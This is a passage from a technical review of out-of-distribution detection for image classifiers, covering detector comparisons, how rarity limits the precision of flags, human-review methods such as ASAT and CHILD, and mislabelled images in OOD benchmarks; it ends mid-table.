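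Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how the artefacts affected the diagnoses by covering each artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and running the network again. Some artefacts had made the network more confident, which explains why softmax confidence could not detect them. Some diagnoses were correct only while the artefact was there. Discarding low-confidence predictions raised accuracy, but it also raised the share of these accidentally correct diagnoses among the remaining OOD predictions, so accuracy alone would have made the system look more trustworthy than it was.

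Discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance removed many of the images with artefacts, but diagnoses were sometimes less accurate on the remaining images than on the full set. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both scores in turn, which gave the most reliable predictions but discarded more images.

Krumpl and colleagues found the same division on ImageNet, this time for unfamiliar classes. They measured how well each score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones, and how well it separates OOD images from each of these groups. The AUROC values are in percent and cover all 56 networks.

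| Score | Correct against wrong | OOD against correct | OOD against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Detectors based on softmax confidence often flag misclassified ID images as OOD. GRAM detects OOD images equally well whether or not the network classifies the ID images correctly, but its score doesn't indicate which ID images are misclassified. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength because they aim to detect OOD inputs.

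In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue instead that a detector should reject whatever the network gets wrong and keep whatever it gets right, including blurred or stylised images. Their detection error rate is the share of all images on which the detector does the opposite. Counting only correctly classified images as ID can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On a ResNet-50, softmax confidence had a miss rate on OOD images 27.5 percentage points higher than GradNorm, a gradient-based score, when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points lower when only the correctly classified ones did.

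In a comparison of nine scores on 45 networks, none consistently beat softmax confidence by a clear margin. With thresholds that accept 99% of correctly classified training images, the average error rate on the VGG-19 network was 31.8% for softmax confidence and 73.0% for the Mahalanobis distance.

That last comparison is weaker evidence about wrong predictions than it seems. Four of the eight test sets contain only unfamiliar classes, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted more than 98% of the images in each of them. Its high error rate on VGG-19 therefore comes mostly from failing at ordinary OOD detection. The results from Krumpl and colleagues and from the medical images are better evidence that the two tasks conflict.

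*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also notes that techniques designed for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting wrong predictions, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for measures that assess both tasks at once. None of these comparisons includes effective rank or neighbour-based LID, so they don't show how well either predicts errors.

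### What to check before relying on the flags

The engineer should test the choice of layer and direction on the network that will be deployed. This requires plausible OOD inputs of at least two kinds, one for choosing the settings and another for evaluating them. Published studies often use the same kind for both. Huang and colleagues, for instance, set their layer weights using a thousand images from each ID and OOD dataset they tested. Their results therefore show how well the method can work when the engineer already has examples from the OOD source the detector will face.

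A detector that worked on one network may fail on another with the same design and training data. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, the pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either alone. Detection improved as accuracy approached the 76.2% of the standard training recipe, then declined slightly among more accurate networks, so accuracy was a poor guide to detection. Recipes that blend training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compress the activations and make them sparser. This would probably affect effective rank and LID directly. For that reason, and because RankFeat's results vary across networks, engineers should remeasure the ID range whenever they retrain the network.

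Image processing can also set off flags. Guglielmo and Masana gave their CIFAR-10 network corrupted versions of familiar images. AUROC was 73% at the logits and 88% at the best hidden layer for JPEG compression, and 80% and 94% for pixelation. A new camera or a change in how a website compresses pictures could produce many flags on images that the network still classifies correctly. The same sensitivity can make a detector look better in tests than it is. Wang and colleagues found this when their resizing method left jagged edges in the OOD images. One check is to pass ID images through the same resizing and compression as the OOD images and see how many the detector flags. Test results can also be misleading if some of the "OOD" images show familiar classes.

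The threshold should be set using ID inputs that were not used in training, because networks often respond differently to images they have already seen. The sample also needs to be fairly large. With 100 held-out inputs, a threshold meant to produce 5% false flags could easily produce anywhere from 2% to 10% in use. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. False flags also add up when an engineer combines several scores. If five independent scores each flag 5% of ID inputs, about 23% of ID inputs will receive at least one flag.

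An overall flag rate of 5% can also hide large differences between classes. If a detector flags 2% of the images in the common classes and 32% of those in a rare class that makes up a tenth of all inputs, the overall rate is still 5%. In a hospital, the rare class might be an uncommon disease that the network already recognises well, and reviewers would spend much of their time checking images of it.

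A detector can miss any number of OOD inputs even when its false-flag rate has been measured perfectly. Using the Mahalanobis distance on VGG-19, with thresholds set on ID images in the usual way, the detector missed nearly every OOD image. The ID scores would not have revealed the problem.

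## How flags are sent to people and how their answers are used

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system misses an average of 60.26% of OOD inputs on medical images. At that rate, the detector catches about 40 of the 100 OOD inputs. A reviewer then has about 535 flags to inspect, of which only about 7% are correct.

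Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because the 495 false flags would remain.

### How rarity and the threshold change the result

The 1% is an assumption. The share of correct flags, called precision, depends on the prevalence $\pi$ (the share of inputs that are OOD), the share $h$ of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the share $f$ of ID inputs that it flags:

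$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

The table shows this formula applied to the bell curves from the previous section, where OOD scores average two standard deviations above ID scores. The AUROC is 92% throughout.

| ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs missed | Correct flags if 0.1% are OOD | If 1% are OOD | If 10% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1% | 11% | 59% |
| 99% | 63% | 4% | 27% | 81% |
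| 99.9% | 86% | 12% | 58% | 94% |

A stricter threshold produces far fewer false flags for the reviewer to check but misses more OOD inputs. When 1% of inputs are OOD, moving from the first row to the last reduces the number of flags from about 560 to 24 and the number of OOD inputs caught from 64 to 14.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that cybersecurity researchers still underestimate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. Similar results keep appearing in other fields, such as the detection of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, compared with 13% for a combination of detectors that raises false alarms 9.4 times as often.

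Precision measured on one set of inputs therefore does not carry over to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector's alerts were right 96% of the time on average in two pools of data where most items were genuine cases, but 18% of the time in a third pool where only 10.5% of items were genuine cases. The formula above predicted 17.7% for the third pool.

The mix of ordinary inputs also affects what share of flags are correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 87.9% that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Harmless cases that were hard to judge set off more alerts than ordinary ones, so precision also depended on how many of them the test included. A batch of heavily compressed photographs could similarly lower precision for an image classifier.

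*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that even a small rise in the false-flag rate adds many false flags, because most inputs are ID. In the example above, a rise from 5% to 6% adds 99 false flags, about as many as there are OOD inputs.

### Asking a person about unusual activations

A reviewer's answer settles one case and can also improve the detector. Several methods use the answers this way, and they work with any OOD score, so their results are not evidence for complexity scores in particular. None of the experiments below uses effective rank, LID or an activation graph.

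None of these experiments used real reviewers either. Ye and colleagues simulate the physicians in their system with benchmark labels, and the other experiments also take the "human" answers from the labels of standard datasets. Those answers are always correct, whereas real reviewers make mistakes and disagree.

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, built an early version, which they call active monitoring.

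1. Group the training activations of each class into clusters, and draw a box around each cluster, with centre $c$ and half-width $r_i$ along dimension $i$.
2. For a new input with activations $a$, measure the distance to each cluster of the predicted class and keep the smallest:
$$d(a) = \min_{\text{clusters}} \; \max_i \frac{|a_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$
3. If the distance exceeds the threshold for that class, ask a person for the correct label. The threshold starts at 1, the edge of the box.
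4. If the network's prediction was right, count the warning as false. When fewer than 90% of warnings have been right, move the cluster centres to fit the new data and raise the threshold.
5. When the person has labelled enough examples of a new class, retrain the network to recognise it.

For example, if a cluster has centre (2, 4) and half-widths (1, 2), an input with activations (3.5, 5) is 1.5 half-widths from the centre in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. Its distance is the larger of these, 1.5, so the monitor flags it for human review.

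Lukina and colleagues trained networks on about half the classes in each of five image datasets and then showed them all the classes. A person could answer questions about 5% of the images, or 10% for one dataset. On CIFAR-10, 75% of the monitor's warnings were right, compared with 53% for softmax confidence. The monitor did best on four of the five datasets but did worse on traffic signs, with 67% against 75%. Learning the new classes worked less well. After retraining, the CIFAR-10 network was 54% accurate, compared with 79% for a network trained on all ten classes from the start.

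About half the inputs were novel at the beginning, which makes high precision much easier to reach. If that share had stayed the same, a monitor with 75% precision would have about 3% precision when only 1% of inputs are novel. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work.

The monitor also gets human feedback only on the inputs it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings, but it may let more unfamiliar inputs through unnoticed.

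### Moving the threshold to limit missed inputs

Vishwakarma and colleagues deal with this by having reviewers also check some accepted inputs. Their system is designed to keep the share of OOD inputs it misses below a limit $\alpha$, such as 5%, with as few reviews as possible.

1. Start with a threshold so low that the detector flags every input.
2. Send each flagged input to a reviewer, who labels it ID or OOD. Send each accepted input to a reviewer with probability $p$, which was 20% in the experiments.
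3. Use the answers to estimate what share of OOD inputs each possible threshold would miss.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimate, and choose the highest threshold for which the total is still at most $\alpha$.
5. Repeat for every new input.

Because reviewers see all the flagged inputs but only some of the accepted ones, a plain count would make the detector look too good. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to OOD inputs found in the spot checks:

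$$\widehat{M}_t(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_u w_u \, \mathbf{1}[s_u \le \lambda].$$

The sum runs over the OOD inputs that reviewers have identified by time $t$, and $s_u$ is an input's score. The weight $w_u$ is 1 if the detector flagged the input and $1/p$ if a spot check found it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_u \le \lambda]$ is 1 if a threshold of $\lambda$ would accept the input and 0 otherwise.

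$N_t$ is the number of OOD inputs so far, which nobody knows exactly once some have passed without review. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, instead divide by the sum of the weights, which the system can calculate. Suppose the threshold has not changed, and reviewers have found 95 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and one in the spot checks. With $p = 0.2$, the one from the spot checks counts as five, so the estimated share missed is $5/(95+5) = 5\%$. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 1%.

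The safety margin is

$$\psi_t = \sqrt{\frac{3c_t}{N_t}\left[2 \ln \ln\left(\frac{3 c_t N_t}{2}\right) + \ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]},$$

where $L$ is the number of thresholds under consideration and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor $c_t$ is 1 as long as reviewers see everything, and grows when more of the OOD inputs come from spot checks. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow here. The system recalculates the threshold after every input, so sooner or later it would act on an estimate that was too low by chance. The wider margin is meant to hold at every step at once.

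Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of OOD inputs missed stays at or below $\alpha$ at all times once there are enough OOD inputs for the bound to apply. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from fixed ID and OOD distributions, that very extreme scores are rare, and that reviewers' answers are correct. The bound does not cover the number of false flags. If the ID inputs change, the threshold still misses the same share of OOD inputs, but reviewers may have far more flagged inputs to read.

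The proven margin is also too wide to be practical. Setting $\delta = 0.2$ allows a one-in-five chance that the limit fails at some point. Even then, with a thousand possible thresholds, the margin shrinks to 5% only after about 17,000 OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore ran their experiments using the same formula with smaller constants, which they chose by simulating coin tosses. The results are encouraging but do not directly test the guarantee.

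With these smaller constants, the method kept misses below 5% on CIFAR-10 using the nearest-neighbour score, while a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs missed far more. Without the margin, misses also exceeded the 5% limit.

The main burden on reviewers comes at the start, when they must review every input. In simulations with different shares of OOD inputs, the system first accepted an input on its own after these numbers of reviews.

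| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs reviewed before the first is accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

Each row comes to about 354 OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD, people would have to review roughly 35,000 inputs before the classifier could answer any without human review. A hospital that reads 30 scans a day would take more than three years to review that many.

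A change in the kind of OOD input is also a problem, because old cases dominate the estimate. In one test, the OOD images changed halfway from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that look more like CIFAR-10. Vishwakarma and colleagues handled this by basing the estimate on a window of only the most recent OOD inputs. A smaller window adapts faster but keeps the margin wide, which causes more false flags. The smallest window they tried held 5,000 OOD inputs, which at 1% prevalence would span half a million inputs.

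### Relearning the score as well

No threshold can fully separate ID from OOD inputs if their scores overlap. Yamada and colleagues' method, ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold), also uses the reviewers' answers to learn a new score.

1. Begin with any existing score, and collect reviews as in the previous method.
2. When reviewers have identified enough new OOD inputs, 100 at first and up to 1,000 later, train a small network $g$ on the classifier's penultimate-layer activations.
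3. Keep the new score only if it accepts clearly more ID inputs than the old one at a safe threshold.
4. Set the threshold with the weighted estimate and a safety margin.

The training in step 2 looks for a score and a provisional threshold that minimise

$$-A(g, \lambda) + \beta\, M(g, \lambda),$$

where $A$ is the share of ID training inputs accepted and $M$ is the weighted share of known OOD inputs missed. With $\beta = 1.5$, missing one percentage point more of the OOD inputs counts as much as accepting 1.5 points fewer of the ID inputs. Yamada and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off at the threshold with a smooth curve so that the network can learn by small adjustments.

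On CIFAR-10, ASAT kept misses below 5%. Starting from the energy score, it eventually increased the share of accepted ID inputs by more than 40% compared with moving the threshold alone. An ordinary classifier trained on the same answers exceeded the 5% limit because its training didn't enforce one. ASAT replaces its starting score at the first successful update, so an engineer who began with effective rank would soon be using a different score.

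The guarantee again covers a slightly different method from the one used in the experiments. A score trained on certain OOD inputs will probably separate those inputs from ID inputs better than it separates new ones, so testing it on them makes misses look rarer than they are. The version with a proof therefore sets a new score's threshold using only reviews collected after that score was trained, and keeps using the old score until there are enough of them. The experiments reused all the reviews and switched scores immediately. Misses still stayed below the limit, and Yamada and colleagues leave the explanation to future research.

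They also simulated 100,000 inputs, 20% of them OOD, to see what different limits cost.

| Limit on missed OOD inputs | First input accepted without review | OOD inputs missed at the end | ID inputs accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004th | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| 5% | 2,534th | 4.2% | 87.4% |
| 10% | 672nd | 9.0% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 209th | 19.0% | 97.7% |

With a 1% limit, which might appeal to a hospital, people had to review two thirds of the inputs before the system accepted any. Even with a 5% limit, the run needed about 36,000 to 60,000 human labels, depending on how many accepted inputs reviewers spot-checked. Around 20,000 of those labels are needed for people to inspect every OOD input.

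Learning from past OOD inputs can make a new kind harder to detect. When the OOD inputs changed from photographs of places to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first missed more of them than the method that moves only the threshold, because ASAT had adapted its score to places. It then recovered and accepted more ID inputs than the simpler method.

### Spending a fixed budget on borderline cases

In both methods, the amount of human review depends on what the detector flags. Ye and colleagues instead fix review at 5% of all inputs and choose which ones to send to people. Their system, CHILD (Clinical Human-In-the-Loop Decision), can be added to any detector without any retraining.

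1. Record the OOD score of every input so far, and find the boundary $\tau$ that best splits the scores into a low and a high group. The splitting rule, Otsu's method, picks the boundary that puts the two group averages furthest apart, taking group sizes into account.
2. Mark out a narrow interval on the accepted side of the boundary. Its width is the gap between the highest score so far and the score that only 1% of inputs exceed.
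3. If an input falls in the interval and some budget remains, ask a physician for a diagnosis. The system converts the diagnosis to ID or OOD by checking whether it is one of the classifier's classes.
4. Store the input's activations in a list of confirmed ID cases or a list of confirmed OOD cases.
5. Adjust the score of each later input according to which list contains the more similar case.

Ye and colleagues chose to ask about inputs on the accepted side because the most dangerous error in a clinic is mistaking an unfamiliar disease for a familiar one. Asking about an input that the detector already rejects with certainty would rarely change the decision.

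With $S_{\text{OOD}}$ and $S_{\text{ID}}$ for the highest cosine similarity to any case on each list, the adjusted score is

$$s'(x) = s(x) + \beta\,\big(S_{\text{OOD}} - S_{\text{ID}} + H\big).$$

The term $H$ is zero unless the closest case has a similarity of at least 0.8. If it does, $H$ is 1 when that case is OOD and −1 when it is ID. With $\beta = 0.08$, similarities of 0.75 to an OOD case and 0.50 to an ID case raise the score by 0.02. Similarities of 0.85 and 0.60 differ by the same amount but raise it by 0.10, because $H$ is now 1.

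On four collections of medical images, CHILD lowered the average share of missed OOD images from 72.63% to 60.26% and raised AUROC from 75.53% to 81.85%. The baseline was OODD, a detector that already adapts to unlabelled inputs during use. The next table gives the percentage of OOD images missed. Its last column is for a version that keeps the score adjustment but picks the images for review at random.

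| Images | OODD alone | With CHILD | With random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC-4) | 85.4 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| Skin diseases (Skin-40) | 75.7 | 73.7 | 82.0 |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) | 51.3 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 78.1 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from skin lesions and bowel tissue. Choosing borderline cases for review matters less than one would expect. Reviewing randomly chosen cases achieves most of the average gain and works better on bowel tissue. Ye and colleagues think the borderline tissue images sometimes resembled one another, so each new answer added little.

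The correct answers seem to matter more, since the system still missed 70.4% of OOD images when it guessed the labels instead of asking. On skin lesions, AUROC nearly levelled off at a budget of 1%, and budgets above 5% brought only small gains.

Otsu's method could place the boundary badly if OOD inputs are rare, because it cuts a single bell-shaped group of scores near the middle. If 99% of inputs are ID, the interval could fall among typical inputs, and physicians would use the review budget confirming that those inputs are ID.

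The 5% budget also does not cover inspecting flags. In the example of 10,000 inputs, physicians would review up to 500 borderline cases, and somebody would still have to inspect the 535 flagged ones.

### Learning from a small labelled sample

Another option is to collect a batch of inputs from deployment, label a few and retrain the network. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, choose which ones to label by looking at gradients. For each unlabelled input $x_i$, they take the network's own prediction $\hat{y}_i$ as if it were correct, and compute how training on it would change the weights. The score is

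$$\tau_i = \big\langle \nabla \ell(x_i, \hat{y}_i) - \overline{\nabla},\; v \big\rangle^2,$$

where $\overline{\nabla}$ is the average gradient on the ID training data and $v$ is the main direction in which the gradients of the batch differ from that average. A high score means that the input would pull the weights in an unusual direction.

A person then labels each selected input with one of the known classes or marks it as none of them. Inputs from known classes, including unusual ones such as a blurred photo of a dog, help retrain the classifier. The rest help train an OOD detector.

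Bai and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% textures. The table shows how the results improved as the number of labels increased.

| Images labelled | Textures missed | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 90.3% |
| 2,000 | 3.6% | 91.1% |

Without any labels, accuracy on the noisy images was 75.1%, so even 100 labels helped the classifier a great deal. They helped detection less, since the Mahalanobis distance on the original network missed only 15.0% of the textures without any labels. The new detector also had the advantage of training on textures before it was tested on them, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect a kind of OOD input that reviewers have not yet seen.

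### The strongest flags or the uncertain ones

Ye and colleagues review uncertain inputs. Bai and colleagues compared labeling uncertain inputs with labeling those with the highest scores, using 100 labels for each, and got their best results from the highest-scoring ones.

| Images chosen for review | Ordinary ID | Noisy ID classes | Textures | Textures missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 | 22.2% |
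| A mixture of both | 25 | 51 | 24 | 36.2% |
| Closest to the threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 | 41.7% |

Choosing images close to the threshold produced only six textures, fewer than the ten or so a random choice would have contained. Six examples are few for training a detector. CHILD needs fewer examples because it only compares new inputs with stored ones. Ye and colleagues did not test it with reviews of the highest scores. The two results therefore do not really conflict.

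The better choice depends on what the reviews are for. If the aim is to find OOD inputs now, reviewing the strongest flags finds many more per review. With the bell curves above and 1% of inputs OOD, the 24 highest-scoring inputs out of 10,000 include about 14 OOD inputs, while reviewing the 313 inputs just below the usual threshold would find about nine. But the classifier would otherwise have given those nine a wrong answer, whereas the 14 had already been stopped.

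Neither choice shows how many OOD inputs the detector misses overall. Estimating that number requires reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs, as in the method of Vishwakarma and colleagues. Because OOD inputs are rare, finding even a few this way takes many reviews. In the same example, checking 5% of the accepted inputs means about 470 reviews and would find around two OOD inputs.

False flags can also help improve a detector. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a product-defect detector that compares each image with a stored set of normal ones. When a reviewer rejects a flag, the system adds that image to the set, so similar images are less likely to be falsely flagged. On pictures of toothbrushes, about 13 labels chosen this way gave an AUROC of 97.2%, compared with 90.1% for the same number chosen at random. But a single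 defect mislabelled as normal would make the detector accept others like it.

CHILD sends every input in its interval for human review until its fixed budget runs out, so an early run of borderline cases could use up the budget before a new disease appears. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a method for adapting classifiers during use, spreads its requests for labels over the whole stream and decides for each batch of inputs whether to request one.

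## What people find when they inspect candidate inputs

The simulated reviewers in these experiments took their answers from dataset labels. People who checked such labels by eye found that many were wrong. They also found images whose correct label nobody could determine, which the simulations leave out.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected the test sets that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet classifiers. They checked 400 random images from each set for objects from any of the thousand ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of images in which they found one. It leaves out images they could not judge, at most 6.7% of a sample.

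| OOD test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's mushroom class. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class appears by chance, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

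Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no ImageNet object is visible anywhere in it. Under this rule, a photograph of an airplane with a dog on the runway would be ID for the cat-dog classifier. That is fair in a benchmark, because a classifier that answers "dog" has correctly recognised an object in the photograph. A reviewer might still want to see the picture, so flagging such images would not always waste the reviewer's time.

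Known objects in out-of-distribution test sets make detectors look worse than they are. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector seemed to miss contained a known object. Even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of about 54% on Species, because it would correctly accept 95% of the images with known objects.

Better networks are penalised more when an image labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) contains an object they were trained to recognise. In one picture of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its confidence was high enough for the detector to accept the image. The benchmark counted that as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole, so its confidence was low and the benchmark credited it with detecting an OOD image.

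When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the miss rate on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The wrong labels had therefore made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on EVA-02, a newer network, using the best of 21 detectors for each test set. Cleaning lowered the average miss rate across the eleven sets from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the rate on SSB-Easy from 30.0% to 7.3%.

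The comparison of SAID with other scores also includes SSB-Hard and Textures. The AUROC values on these two sets are probably too low for every detector, and small differences between detectors there may not mean much.

### A clean test set, and plain black images

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built their own test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Because nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, the screen showed the five classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. They removed an image if any part of an object from an ImageNet class was visible or if they could not decide.

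The reviewers had to research many inputs before deciding whether to count them as OOD. ImageNet's orangutan class lists several names, including the scientific name of the Bornean species. The reviewers did not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because it fits some of the other names. They counted northern elephant seals as OOD because elephant seals, unlike sea lions, have no external ears.

On NINCO, the best combination was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. It missed 27.5% of images on average across classes, but the rate varied widely. The detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which the classifier mistook for bagels. A similar network trained on more classes correctly named the fur seals in 92% of images, so they do look different enough to tell apart.

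The team also made 17 kinds of synthetic image that any good detector should catch, such as plain black rectangles and noise. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it, and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. The table shows the percentage of images missed in four of the tests. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

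| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
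| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A broken or covered camera produces this kind of image. If the score doesn't flag it, a reviewer who could reject it at a glance never sees it. Some of the scores that did best on natural photographs failed on such images, so good results on NINCO do not guarantee good results on much easier inputs.

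Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test effective rank or LID. A plain black image probably has a very low effective rank, so only a detector that flags low values would be likely to catch it.

### Unfamiliar objects inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for the opposite error, OOD images among images that researchers use as ID. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, marking 474 as showing no ImageNet class and another 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine these 2,597 images.

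For each image, the annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could pick an ImageNet class or name something else
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label

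They worked in three stages.

1. Two experienced annotators judged every image independently. Each could call it OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, an annotator had to name the object and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture.
2. If the two verdicts agreed, that verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and the three reviewed the image together. Unless all three agreed, they marked it ambiguous.

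One image was labeled "electric ray" but showed a Denison barb, a small striped fish. The annotators had to rule out every similar ImageNet class before accepting the image as out-of-distribution.

| Verdict in ReImageNet | Images | Confirmed OOD | Known class | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 43.2% | 41.6% | 15.2% |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 21.2% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| All | 2,597 | 25.2% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

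The first row shows why one round of review may not be enough. ReImageNet's annotators had decided that these 474 images showed nothing from ImageNet, but the new annotators found a known object in 197 of them. The percentages in the last column are also much larger than the 6.7% or less that Bitterwolf and colleagues could not judge. They had sampled at random, whereas one team had already failed to label these images.

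Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report how many images reached the third stage, so the rate of agreement between the first two annotators is unknown. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because both annotators saw the same GPT-5.4 description. If it misled both of them in the same way, nobody looked at the image again.

### What detectors do with the confirmed images

The 655 confirmed images cover 522 kinds of object and make up the Fi-ImageNet-1k test set. They are hard because people mistook them for examples of an ImageNet class when the dataset was first built. About 55% show a close relative of that class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others match it only loosely, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

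With the EVA-02 network, the best of the 21 detectors missed 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. A reader who saw only the best AUROC, 84.2%, would not expect a detector to miss about two images in three. None of the 21 detectors measures effective rank, LID or the activation graph.

The paper gives two figures for the lowest FPR95. The best result for classifiers trained on ImageNet is 64.4%, from DINOv3, a large network, with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. The other figure, about 51%, comes from SigLIP 2, an image-text model that works like CLIP and needs no training on ImageNet.

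When SigLIP 2 compared each image only with the names of the ImageNet classes, it missed 71.8% of the out-of-distribution images. The team then had GPT-5.4 list 20 lookalikes from outside ImageNet for every class, added their names to the comparison, and flagged an image if too much of its similarity went to the added names. This lowered the miss rate to 51.3%, and adding words from a general dictionary brought it to 51.2%.

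The same model's figure was much lower, at 6.0%, when the added names were the correct labels of the 655 images. This is not a usable detector, since nobody has the correct labels in advance, but it shows that the model's features separate most of these images from ImageNet classes once somebody knows what to compare them with. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that ID data alone cannot determine which differences matter.

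### Nobody seems to have inspected complexity-based flags

Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from sets that other researchers had assembled, mostly by class name. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from images that earlier annotators had set aside. Neither group used a complexity score to choose candidates, so the percentages measure errors by annotators and dataset builders, not what a reviewer would find in a queue of inputs with unusual effective ranks or activation graphs.

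A brief search found no study in which people inspected inputs flagged from hidden activations and reported what those inputs were. The closest finding is that most apparent misses on Species contained known objects, but a detector had accepted those images, not flagged them.

The ImageNet results allow a rough guess at what such a review queue might contain for an ordinary score. At the usual threshold, the best ImageNet-trained detector would flag about 2,420 of the 48,365 ID validation images with a settled verdict and 233 of the 655 OOD ones. Only 9% of the flags would be correct, compared with 25% of the candidates that ReImageNet's annotators had set aside.

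### Deciding on unfamiliar cases with AI help

Sending an unfamiliar input to a person is useful only if the person does better than the model. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan tested this on three tasks, with 1,296 online participants for each. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to guess a person's profession from a short biography.

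The models were trained only on older defendants or longer biographies, so defendants under about 25 and biographies under 281 characters were out-of-distribution (OOD). Each participant judged ten in-distribution (ID) and ten OOD cases. The table gives accuracy in percent for participants working without help and for the model alone.

| Task | ID: people | ID: model | OOD: people | OOD: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
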